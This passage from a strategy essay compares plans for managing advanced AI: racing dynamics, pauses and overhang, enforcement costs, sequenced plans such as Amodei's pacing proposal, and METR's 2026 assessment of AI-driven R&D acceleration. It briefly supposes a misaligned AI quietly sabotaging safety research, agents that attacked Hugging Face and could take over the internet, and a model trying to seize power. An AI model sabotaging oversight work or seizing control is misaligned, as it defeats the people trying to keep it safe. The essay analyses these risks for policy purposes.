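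A new method then halves the risk to one percentage point for each month skipped. If both companies still skipped ten months, the risk would fall to 10 percent, and each company's prospects would be worth 0.675 to it. But a company that skipped twelve months while its rival skipped ten would raise the value of its own prospects to about 0.685. The rival has the same reason to hurry, so both skip more months until each skips 20 and the risk is back at 20 percent.

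In this example the final risk is e/(2 + e), where e is enmity, defined as in "Racing to the Precipice". The formula does not include the danger of each skipped month, so reducing that danger does not change the final risk. Reducing enmity from 0.5 to 0.2 would lower the risk to about 9 percent. A law that limited both companies to skipping ten months would also preserve the benefit of the new method, because the companies couldn't use the method to go faster.

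Even without such a law, safety research helps if companies run out of ways to speed up. If there were only 12 months of testing to skip, the new method would lower the risk to 12 percent, and any further improvement would lower it more. Modeling Cooperation therefore expects small safety improvements to help most reliably when companies are already reckless, since careful companies have more room to take new risks. The group thinks a discovery is very unlikely to raise the total risk, because this requires restrictive assumptions.

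Stafford and colleagues describe conditions under which that could happen between states. In their model, each state can wait, deploy a weaker but better-understood version of a technology, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. States learn as they wait, and a state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology without risk.

In one of their examples, one state is a step ahead and enmity is 0.3. If the most powerful version carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster, both states can hold back. Below about 17 percent, both deploy it at once. The example implies that reducing this risk from 21 to 16 percent raises the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4 to about 17 percent. Even reducing it to 6 percent would leave the overall risk at about 6 percent, still above the original 4 percent. The change is so abrupt partly because the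 model has only three levels of knowledge.

When enmity between states is high, they may deploy the most powerful version of an AI system anyway, so making that version safer is more likely to help. When enmity is lower, Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share safety results until those results greatly reduce the risk, or work on making a weaker version safer so that states choose it instead.

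A country that extends its lead to gain time for alignment could also provoke its rival into taking more risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a capable but hostile state may gamble on an unsafe system when it is behind and become more cautious if it catches up.

### What builds up during a pause

If governments ban the training of better AI while chips keep improving, companies may be able to train much larger systems as soon as the ban ends. This is called hardware overhang. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, it will grow almost sixfold in five years.

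AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies* concluded that there were no precedents for overhang. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, land speed records came up as a partial exception and the US Navy between the world wars as a possible one. The lack of clear precedents is some evidence against a sudden jump after a pause, but one AI Impacts reader points out that AI may differ from the many technologies whose progress depends on research into the technology itself. AI progress may depend mainly on computing power, which gets cheaper even during a pause.

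*Cruxes for overhang* considers whether AI progress after a pause would resume at its old rate or catch up to where it would have been without the pause. Suppose a dangerous system is three years away when a five-year pause begins. If progress resumes at the old rate, the system arrives three years after the pause ends, which gives people time to see it coming. If progress catches up immediately, the system arrives as soon as the pause ends, almost without warning. According to the post, the outcome would probably fall somewhere in between. Catching up could, however, let a company that paused alone recover much of its lead.

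Governments could soften the jump by lifting the limit gradually. If the limit on training grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year after the five-year pause, it would take three years to catch up with the hardware. Plan A of *AI 2040* would also make new data centers easy to destroy, in case its agreement failed. Neither measure removes the ideas that researchers accumulate in the meantime. One commenter on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* thinks a pause is useful only if governments use it to set up rules that reduce the risk afterwards.

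A partly successful halt to AI development may be worse than no halt. Martin and co-authors warn that it could slow careful developers more than careless ones. Defenders and alignment researchers would then lose the lead they rely on.

### The cost of enforcing limits

In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that enforcement would have to become stricter as powerful AI became easier to build. A government might start by controlling chip exports and end up approving every new model and restricting where researchers can go. Officials with that much control over AI would also be well placed to abuse it, for example by seizing power.

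The history of encryption shows how controls on a technology can hurt defenders. The US government restricted exports of encryption software for fear that criminals would use it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping. The case also shows that independent courts can help undo a mistake.

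Legislators could therefore limit enforcers' powers in advance, require judicial review and give the rules an expiry date. Buterin's all-or-nothing chip approvals would be one such limit. However, expiry dates make it harder to maintain a halt that has to last decades.

Limits on AI can also deprive defenders of useful tools. If developers train models not to look for software flaws, hospitals lose a way to find flaws in their own systems, while a determined attacker can train a different model. A halt like MIRI's would harm defenders less because people could keep using existing applications. But defenders wouldn't get better ones, including AI that might help verify the agreement.

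Project Glasswing reduces this problem by giving selected organizations early access. Kapoor and Narayanan consider such programs important but insufficient, because many schools, hospitals and small government agencies lack the capacity to defend themselves.

### Defenses that help attackers

Software that automatically searches for flaws helps whoever runs it. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that for years free tools have been far better than people at some of this work. Defenders benefited because they had deeper access to their own systems and could repair what they found. The change was still painful, since teenagers could bring down major shopping sites in the early years of the internet.

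AI could cause a similar period of danger. Anyone who stole the details of Anthropic's backlog of open-source flaws would have a long list of possible targets. Programs like Project Glasswing can reduce the risk by protecting the list and by paying people to fix flaws as well as find them.

Releasing a model openly helps defenders who can't afford commercial products, but it makes later limits much harder to enforce. If people have downloaded a model 10,000 times and a government finds 99 percent of the copies, 100 remain, and their owners can copy them again. A treaty could still prevent developers from training the next model, but it could not reliably stop people from running this one. Developers should therefore delay open release at least until defenders have made the most important repairs.

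### Limiting access or building resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think these conflicts reflect a deeper disagreement about what AI will become. If it becomes superintelligent, governments may want only a few organizations to have it, because a few are easier to watch than thousands. But if AI is a normal technology, the main danger comes from people misusing it, and concentrating it makes society more fragile. When many products rely on one model, a single flaw affects them all, as when computer worms attacked Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Concentration also means that fewer outside researchers can study the model, and that society may be unprepared if someone steals it.

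Openness, by contrast, gives more people the means to defend themselves and prevents a few companies from controlling AI, but it could make a superintelligence impossible to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that a compromise between the two approaches would work.

Most of their proposals avoid the conflict. They recommend protecting democratic institutions, improving governments' technical expertise, and creating early warning systems and protections for whistleblowers. All of these would help whether or not AI becomes superintelligent. The conflict is limited to measures such as open models, stronger competition and dividing authority among several regulators.

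Even there, delaying open release can reconcile the two approaches if the danger is misuse and defenders can prepare for it. The delay lengthens Toner's adaptation buffer, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run. A delay doesn't resolve the conflict if no defense is possible or if the model itself might try to take power. Governments then have to decide which danger is worse.

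For now, Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously promote openness and prepare to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. This is reasonable for competition policy, which governments can reverse, but it works poorly for the open release of a dangerous model, because nobody can take the model back.

### Keeping later choices open

Strategies also differ in how easily governments can abandon them. Martin and co-authors compare cooperative development, a national race and a halt. Cooperative development is the easiest to switch from. A national race is much harder to leave, because rivals will have started their own projects and stopped trusting one another. Martin and co-authors think a government that has halted development may be able to return to cooperation, with a risk of overhang, but probably can't switch to a national race.

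The nuclear arms race supports their view, although it also shows that countries can change direction. The first strategic arms agreement came 23 years after the first Soviet bomb test, a delay that would be far too long if powerful AI arrived by 2030.

Cooperation keeps these choices open only if governments carry it out carefully. If they encourage the open release of very capable models, a later halt may be impossible to enforce and a national project may have no lead over its rivals. Someone who is unsure how hard alignment is should therefore prefer measures such as chip tracking and better model security, which keep more of these choices open.

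Waiting before an irreversible step can be worthwhile even if the step is probably safe. Suppose releasing a model openly is worth 10 if the model is harmless and −100 if it is dangerous. Waiting a year loses 2 and reveals which it is. The developer should wait if it thinks the chance of danger is more than 2 percent. But if the year reveals nothing, the developer has lost 2 and faces the same decision again.

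Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing AI policy on such calculations because nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities. The example still shows what a delay has to achieve to be worthwhile. Waiting can postpone useful medicines or give a rival time to catch up, so people need a plan for learning something in the meantime.

Keeping other options open can also undermine an agreement. A country that keeps a large reserve of chips in case a treaty fails is better prepared to race, which gives its rival a reason to keep a reserve too. Governments that want a lasting agreement eventually have to give up some of their other options to convince each other that they will comply.

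## Plans that combine the three in sequence

People who don't want to commit to a single route can plan to switch between routes, but they have to decide in advance when to switch. A sequenced plan consists of an order of steps, a trigger for moving to the next step, and a fallback if the trigger never comes. For example, a family might plan to wait for the snow to clear and then drive to the coast, but take the train if it hasn't cleared by Friday.

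Plan A of *AI 2040* has all three parts, since its pause at expert-level AI ends only once people are confident that the systems are aligned. Other proposals are portfolios, in which people work on everything at once with no rule for switching between approaches. *Superintelligence Strategy* is closer to a portfolio, since governments would pursue deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness at the same time. Buterin's d/acc is a portfolio of defenses with a soft pause as its only fallback.

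### The case for a portfolio

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky described his approach to misaligned AI as a playbook rather than a plan. He used "plan" for cases where people will almost certainly fail without reaching several difficult goals. He thought humanity had a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the effort to prevent one stopped growing. So he looked for measures that would each help a little if they partly succeeded and a lot if they fully succeeded, even if people neglected the other measures.

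He chose four measures: alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, a careful AI company that is also successful, and security against theft. Standards, for example, can start weak and grow stronger. At first, a few companies adopt a voluntary standard that is easy to evade. Companies that refuse get a worse reputation and have trouble hiring, so more of them join. When governments decide to regulate, they copy the standard and hire the people who run it.

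Karnofsky considered the careful company the riskiest of the four, because outsiders can't easily tell whether its leaders deserve their trust. He also disclosed that his wife is the president of Anthropic.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50 percent, and each of four measures removes a fifth of the remaining risk. All four together lower it to about 20 percent, and any three lower it to about 26 percent, so losing one does limited damage. But if survival requires all four to succeed, and each has an independent 50 percent chance, the chance of survival is only about 6 percent. A portfolio is therefore attractive if partial success counts. Karnofsky knew that many people disagreed with him about this and wanted something more like a plan.

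The playbook also sets no condition for when a careful company should stop. Karnofsky suggested that most people choose among the measures by what they are good at, which is sensible advice for someone looking for a job but doesn't help a company make that decision.

### Using AI labor before AI becomes dangerous

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed a framework in 2025 that does address when to stop. He compares how capable the best AI systems are with how capable they could be before people could no longer develop them safely. Three abilities help people stay within the safe range:

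- Safety progress extends the range.
- Risk evaluation shows how close the best systems are to its edge.
- Capability restraint lets people hold development back when the edge is near.

A sequenced plan can combine these abilities by starting with safety progress and using evaluation to decide when to fall back on restraint.

Carlsmith would use AI labor to strengthen all three. AI systems could do alignment research, forecast risks, and help governments check that others are keeping an agreement. The best time for this is when AI is capable enough to help a great deal but still too weak to overpower people who take precautions.

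An example with invented numbers shows why AI labor alone isn't enough. Suppose the best system is 10 points below the edge of the safe range. Capability rises by one point a month and the edge by half a point, so capability reaches the edge in 20 months. If AI labor doubles both rates, capability reaches the edge in 10 months. If restraint keeps capability growing at one point a month while AI labor doubles safety progress, the gap stays at 10 points. So the plan works only if people direct AI labor toward safety more than their competitors direct it toward capability.

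Carlsmith discusses several ways this could fail. A misaligned system might do good work on capability while quietly sabotaging the safety research. People might be unable to tell good safety work from bad. Dangerous capabilities might also arrive before useful ones, leaving no period when AI could be used safely. In that last case, restraint is the only one of the three abilities that would still help, so the framework depends on coordination more than its emphasis on AI labor suggests.

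### A twenty-year prohibition

"A Narrow Path", a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI and three co-authors, begins with restraint. It has three phases:

1. Countries prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years. They also prohibit some of the routes to it, such as AI systems that improve other AI systems, and license the development of powerful models.
2. They build international institutions so that the prohibition doesn't collapse when countries become rivals or someone breaks the rules. These include a safety commission, a joint research laboratory and a tribunal.
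3. Researchers develop a science of intelligence that lets engineers predict what an AI will be able to do before they build it. Countries then develop powerful AI that people can control.

Each phase prepares for the next, so the next begins when the earlier work is finished. If that work is unfinished, the natural fallback is to keep the prohibition. This makes research delays relatively harmless, but it doesn't help if the prohibition itself fails. If the risk of collapse is constant, an agreement with a 50 percent chance of lasting ten years has only a 25 percent chance of lasting twenty. The institutions in the second phase are supposed to improve those odds, so countries have to build them early in the twenty years.

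The first phase can begin with national laws, before any treaty exists. But a national law binds only the companies under its jurisdiction, so the hardest transition is from the first phase to the second, when rivals have to accept the same prohibition.

### Making useful tools arrive earlier

In "AI Tools for Existential Security" (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the research group Forethought favor changing the order in which AI applications arrive by speeding up three groups of them. The first would help people see what is coming, for example by making better forecasts. The second would help them negotiate and check that everyone keeps their promises. The third would reduce particular dangers, for example by automating alignment research or detecting dangerous pathogens.

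Once a model is capable of an application, someone still has to collect data, build a product and persuade people to use it. Suppose models become good enough in 2028 to help inspectors verify a treaty, dangerous systems arrive in 2029, and companies would normally start selling a verification tool in 2030. If people collect the data and train the inspectors beforehand, the tool could be in use by late 2028, before the dangerous systems arrive, without anyone having to slow those systems down.

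The plan is triggered when models become good enough for a given tool, which is easier to recognize than most triggers because people can try it. Even a tool that arrives late may be of some use.

But a tool that helps two governments find a good compromise might also help two companies agree to weaken a safety law, and better research automation can speed up capability as well as alignment. These tools also can't make a government want a deal. They help most when both sides would benefit from one but can't work out the terms or trust each other to keep them.

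### Evaluators, then companies, then countries

The best test of a sequence in practice is the one that Anthropic's chief executive proposed on September 12, 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sets out three steps:

1. Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. They check that the company follows its own safety practices, and they report incidents.
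2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

He adds that the steps don't have to come strictly in this order. Starting with evaluators makes sense, though, because companies can't hold one another to a limit that nobody can check.

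Amodei's argument for slowing down today is similar to Carlsmith's argument about timing. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. Researchers can learn much more about what can go wrong from current models. He worries that in 6 to 12 months, agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger.

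The first step has advanced furthest. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to give evaluators the same kind of access, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Anthropic then agreed to admit six people from METR. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that their access is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team but excludes user data, legal material and the design of the models. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, but it can ask for redactions in categories agreed beforehand.

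Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a common fund. According to The Standard's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, more than 100 researchers signed a letter asking for evaluators that have no other significant business with AI companies and whose pay doesn't depend on their findings. METR takes no money from AI companies, so its access is the better test of whether the step is working.

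In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that employee-like access has fallen somewhat short of what was promised, because companies still have trade secrets to protect. He also doubts that audits will restrain anyone unless a bad result has consequences.

The second step has produced no binding limit, since the White House Accord is voluntary. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, asks for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and could pass such a bill, though the White House may not welcome it.

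On the third step, Amodei welcomes the planned incident channel between the United States and China but also wants to keep restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. These aims conflict if China sees the talks as a way of keeping it behind.

### Anthropic's speed limit

The later steps have not begun, but Anthropic has adopted some limits of its own. Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new advanced model to help build later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days.

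The wait limits how fast AI can improve itself. Even if a model could design its successor in an instant, a 14-day wait would allow at most about 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. The effect is much smaller at present, because building a model takes far longer than two weeks and the company can keep using older models in the meantime. If a generation takes ten weeks, the wait lengthens it to twelve at most. The rule is therefore mainly a precaution in case AI development speeds up, and even then 26 generations a year could be far too many for people to check.

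Anthropic used the delay in training its next model to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Training is due to start in January, but Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by then. This is a small sequential plan, with safety work, a condition for continuing, and a longer delay if the condition isn't met. Its weakness is that Anthropic itself decides whether the condition is met. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models, less than two weeks after its shares began trading. Its new shareholders will therefore be watching how long the delays last.

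The larger plan's fallback is Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find this out. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he also discusses Nathan Calvin's complaints about the company, one of which is that in February it dropped its pledge to pause. If the other companies and governments never agree to a limit, the plan depends on a promise that Anthropic has made harder to enforce.

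### Regulating at home first

As Rodriguez and Cox summarize it, Kokotajlo's later proposal is to regulate American companies first and then invite China to match the rules. The trigger for the invitation is clear, because everyone can see when a law takes effect. The invitation is also more credible from a country that already follows the rules it is proposing.

If China refuses, the United States can keep its rules for a while, and how long depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American research. Suppose China is seven months behind and American companies slow to half their usual speed. China then catches up in 14 months if it continues at full speed, but needs almost six years if losing access to new American ideas cuts its speed to 60 percent. Kokotajlo believes that China largely follows American progress, which would make this order much safer than it first appears. If he is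 wrong, the United States has about a year to persuade China before it has to choose between keeping its rules and keeping its lead.

Amodei also puts coordination among democracies before a global agreement, but he relies more on chip restrictions to keep China behind. Both plans could start with the new Congress. "A Narrow Path" could too, but its prohibition would require much more from legislators.

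| Plan | First step | Trigger for the next step | Fallback | Most fragile assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's framework | Use AI labor on safety, evaluation and restraint | Evaluations show that capability is near the edge of the safe range | Hold capability back | AI does honest safety work before it becomes dangerous |
| "A Narrow Path" | Prohibit superintelligence and some routes to it | Countries finish the earlier phase | Keep the prohibition | The prohibition lasts 20 years |
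| "We Must Pace the Frontier" | Embedded evaluators | Companies agree, then governments | Anthropic stops on its own | Rivals accept a common limit |
| "AI Tools for Existential Security" | Prepare data, products and users | Models become good enough for each tool | Use the tools late | People adopt the tools before the danger arrives |
| Domestic regulation first | American rules for American companies | The rules take effect | Keep the rules while the lead lasts | Chinese progress depends on American research |
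| Karnofsky's playbook | All four measures at once | None | The other measures | Partial success reduces the risk |

### A disputed trigger at Anthropic

Several of these plans need people to notice when AI is speeding up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 investigating whether this was happening at Anthropic, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5.

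METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own index of capability had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and it tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

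Suppose a plan requires companies to slow down once AI has doubled the pace of progress. Someone who wanted to continue could argue on several grounds that it hasn't done so yet. The estimate of 1.9 is slightly below 2. If AI caused only 80 percent of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how researchers analyze the tests, and falls to 1.4 if they include other companies' models.

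The starting point is also open to dispute. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. For example, a company that used to gain 15 points a year and now gains 28.5 is progressing 1.9 times as fast. If the normal rate had been 20 points, it would be progressing only 1.4 times as fast.

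Anthropic faces this question in practice, because its Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks the company has already crossed it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's findings. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the company would publish a report in the coming weeks explaining where it stood against its policy.

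People outside the company were also slow to see the acceleration, partly because much of the evidence came from models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz thinks someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have argued that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump. The assessment also took about 12 weeks from start to publication. At twice the old pace, that is enough time for progress that would previously have taken nearly six months.

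This supports Amodei's decision to put evaluators first, since nobody could have settled the question from outside. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. An American official may trust METR's judgment anyway, but a Chinese official deciding whether to slow down in return would have much less reason to. An international agreement therefore needs a trigger that each side can check for itself, such as the number of chips in use.

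A plan can reduce disputes by stating in advance how to treat uncertainty. If companies have to slow down only when the bottom of the range for the speedup reaches 2, the best estimate has to reach about 2.5, assuming the range stays proportionally as wide as METR's. A best estimate of about 1.4 is enough if they have to slow down when the top of the range reaches 2. Anthropic had already put the speedup at 1.5 or more in September, when it released Claude Opus 5.5, so this stricter rule might have applied weeks before METR published anything.

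The stricter rule will cause more false alarms, which matters less if the required step causes little disruption. A company could lengthen its waiting period from 14 days to 60 on weak evidence and reverse the change a few months later. Governments would probably want much stronger evidence before they halted development, and if they wait for it, they need to be able to start the halt within days.

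## Where labs, advocacy groups and strategists stand

Almost everyone in this debate supports some alignment research, some common rules and some better defenses, so a list of what an organization supports does not reveal what it would put first. Three tests are more useful:

- The bottleneck it names is the problem that, by its own account, people must solve before they can solve the others. This is easy to check but also easy to fake, since a statement costs nothing.
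- Its money and staff show which work it actually does. They can mislead, though. In 2021 Buterin gave cryptocurrency worth about $665 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. The institute now campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but Buterin is still on the defense route.
- Its choices when aims conflict show what it will give up. A company that finds an alignment problem a week before a launch has to delay the launch or accept the risk. Research groups and writers seldom face such choices, so for them the best evidence is what they recommend.

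The table applies these tests to fourteen actors. The date is that of the main evidence for each entry.

| Actor | Date | Bottleneck it names | Money and staff | When aims conflict | Changed in 2025–26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nov 2026 | Alignment for now, then a shared limit on superintelligence | Frontier models, alignment research, subsidized tools for defenders | Paused training twice, then resumed | Yes: asks for shared limits |
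| Anthropic | Nov 2026 | Alignment, with more time secured by law | Frontier models, with more staff moving to safety | Delayed its next model but rejects a full pause | Yes: dropped its pause pledge, then called for slower progress |
| Google DeepMind | Apr 2025, Nov 2026 | Alignment and protection against misuse | Frontier models and safety research | Supports a slower pace in principle | Yes: endorsed slower progress |
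| Meta | Jul 2025 | None | Frontier models | Promises care over which models it releases openly | Yes: more cautious about open release |
| MIRI | 2025 | Coordination | Treaty design and public communication | Would keep a halt for decades if research is slow | No: changed in 2024 |
| PauseAI | 2023 | Coordination | Volunteers, protests and lobbying | Would pause despite the lost benefits | No |
| ControlAI | 2024 | Coordination | Campaigns aimed at lawmakers and the public | Would keep its prohibition if research is late | No |
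| Future of Life Institute | Oct 2025 | Coordination | Campaigns, policy work and grants | Would keep a ban until scientists and the public agree to end it | Yes: from a six-month pause to a ban |
| AI Futures Project | Jul 2026 | Coordination, to gain time for alignment | Scenarios and forecasts | Would let China catch up to get a deal | Yes: from forecasting to recommending |
| Redwood Research | 2025 | Alignment, given little political will | Research on controlling AI that may be misaligned | Would make the best use of whatever time a company allows | No |
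| Forethought | 2025 | None | Research on coups, useful AI tools and other neglected problems | Would leave to later AI whatever can wait | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2025 | None | Model testing, with grants for alignment and resilience | Can advise a company but not stop it | Yes: new name and more focus on security |
| Buterin | Jan 2025 | Defense | Writing and donations | Rejects defenses that concentrate power | Yes: added a soft pause as a fallback |
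| Narayanan and Kapoor | Apr 2025 | Defense | Academic research and writing | Favor openness over keeping AI in a few hands | No |

Two advocacy groups have moved toward supporting stricter agreements. MIRI worked on alignment for most of its history, but in January 2024 it gave priority to policy and public communication because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute organized an open letter calling for a six-month pause, which never happened. In October 2025 it organized the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence, with no fixed end date.

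The AI Futures Project's position is clear from how it has used its staff's time. It wrote in its announcement of *AI 2040* that it had spent most of the past year on the scenario.

Google DeepMind and Meta are harder to place because they have published less about their order of priorities. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical safety concentrated on misuse and misalignment. In November 2026 its chair, Demis Hassabis, endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact under which humans must always control AI, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Nearly everyone can accept that principle, so the endorsement doesn't show what Google DeepMind would give up for it. In his July 2025 letter on Meta's plans, Mark Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone and didn't name a bottleneck.

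### Companies that compete and ask to slow down

Anthropic and OpenAI fund alignment research and race to build the most capable models, but both now ask for slower progress. In a nine-hour span on September 12, 2026, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

Amodei describes Anthropic's position as a "race to the top", in which a company that behaves responsibly gets its rivals to copy it. For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. The method works best for the leading company, but Amodei accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that the argument doesn't justify racing for first,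 since a company can also set an example from second place.

Amodei rejects a pause for three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes people can build it safely. The first reason would not apply if every country paused, so Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. His answer would show whether he objects mainly because coordination is too hard, or would put alignment first even if coordination were possible.

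Anthropic has shifted staff toward safety. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, mostly from teams that train and run its models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. These figures don't show how many people still work on making the models more capable.

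The six-week delay to Anthropic's next model is better evidence, because it uses up part of a lead. Amodei calls the delay substantial because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead China by more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only about 12 to 23 percent of a six-to-12-month lead over China.

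The delay may have hurt Anthropic's standing with investors less than its position against rivals. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company had just raised $81 billion in the largest public share offering on record, and that its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay. Other news may have caused the rise, but a delay is weaker evidence that a company would accept a large financial loss for safety if investors don't punish the company for it.

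OpenAI's statements fit all three routes. In April, Altman's *Our principles* (2026) treated the question of who will hold power as central. OpenAI has also written that a safer future is one where power is widely spread and more people help build a "resilience ecosystem", which is close to Buterin's view. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the company's slowdown to the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI responded with more monitoring, security and alignment research.

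By November OpenAI's leaders were emphasizing coordination. Pachocki proposed on November 22 that developers agree on a capability limit until they can monitor their models better, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. Altman expects monitoring and alignment to hold progress back at first. He thinks society will soon have to decide how large a gap in intelligence it can accept, because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes his post).

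If researchers solved alignment, Anthropic's Dario Amodei would lose much of his reason for slowing down, but OpenAI would still want a limit. OpenAI is now closer to the coordination route in what it identifies as the bottleneck.

The proposal is still vague. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it doesn't say where the first limit should be or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, but nobody can test that promise until the company believes it could build superintelligence.

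OpenAI's position has also changed so quickly that any classification of it needs a date. Fortune (2026) reports that a tax filing released in November 2025 showed the company had dropped its earlier language about safety from its mission statement. A year later, the company was asking for limits on its own technology.

Judging by their conduct, both companies are still taking the alignment-first route. They pause for their own safety work and then resume competing, while asking for rules that would let them pause longer without falling behind.

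### Other hard placements

The UK AI Security Institute funds both defense and alignment. In 2024 the British government announced up to £8.5 million in grants for research on protecting society from AI, and in July 2025 the institute launched an alignment fund of about £15 million. The alignment fund is larger, but most of the institute's work is testing models rather than making grants. Developers can use the test results to see what to fix, defenders to learn about new threats, and governments to base rules on evidence. The institute's work is therefore best described as a mix of all three routes.

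The plan a person prefers may not be the one they would work on. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, considers close international cooperation the safest plan and would put coordination first if governments were willing. Because he doubts they will be, he advises most people to work on alignment, mainly on plans that need only a company or a small team inside one.

Martin and co-authors list both Anthropic and Buterin as supporters of cooperative development, although the two name different bottlenecks. Both fit the strategy because it needs careful developers to build aligned systems, which must then protect society. Anthropic works mainly on the first part and Buterin on the second.

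Anthropic and Buterin share a two-part strategy, but they would disagree if the parts conflicted, because they differ on who should hold the power it creates. Anthropic gives its strongest hacking tools only to organizations it has vetted, while Buterin wants defenses that no small group controls. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants chip restrictions that keep China behind, while Buterin's emergency brake would slow every country's chips equally.

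### Three doctrines about the future of AI

Many disagreements about order come from different predictions. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines:

- Under the dominance doctrine, the first country or company to build superintelligence will control it and be able to disarm all its rivals cheaply. This favors getting a lead and solving alignment before the lead runs out.
- Under the extinction doctrine, people will lose control of superintelligence, and humanity will probably die out or permanently lose its power. This favors coordination for anyone who thinks alignment research can't finish in time.
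- Under the replacement doctrine, AI will take over much of the work people do, but countries and economies will continue in recognizable form. This favors ordinary regulation and resilience.

Amadori and colleagues describe the doctrines as predictions, and the orderings given here are those that follow most naturally from these predictions. In both the dominance and extinction doctrines, superintelligence arrives soon. The two differ mainly on whether its builders can control it.

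Such predictions can lead people with the same values to disagree about a halt. Suppose a long halt would cut the risk of catastrophe in half, but delayed medicines and other harms would be as bad as adding ten percentage points to that risk. Amadori and colleagues repeat estimates of more than 95 percent from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, 10 to 25 percent from Amodei (including deliberate misuse), and 0 percent from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The halt would remove more than 47 points of risk by Yudkowsky's estimate, 5 to 12.5 by Amodei's and none by LeCun's. Yudkowsky should therefore support it, LeCun should oppose it, and Amodei's answer depends on where in his range the risk lies.

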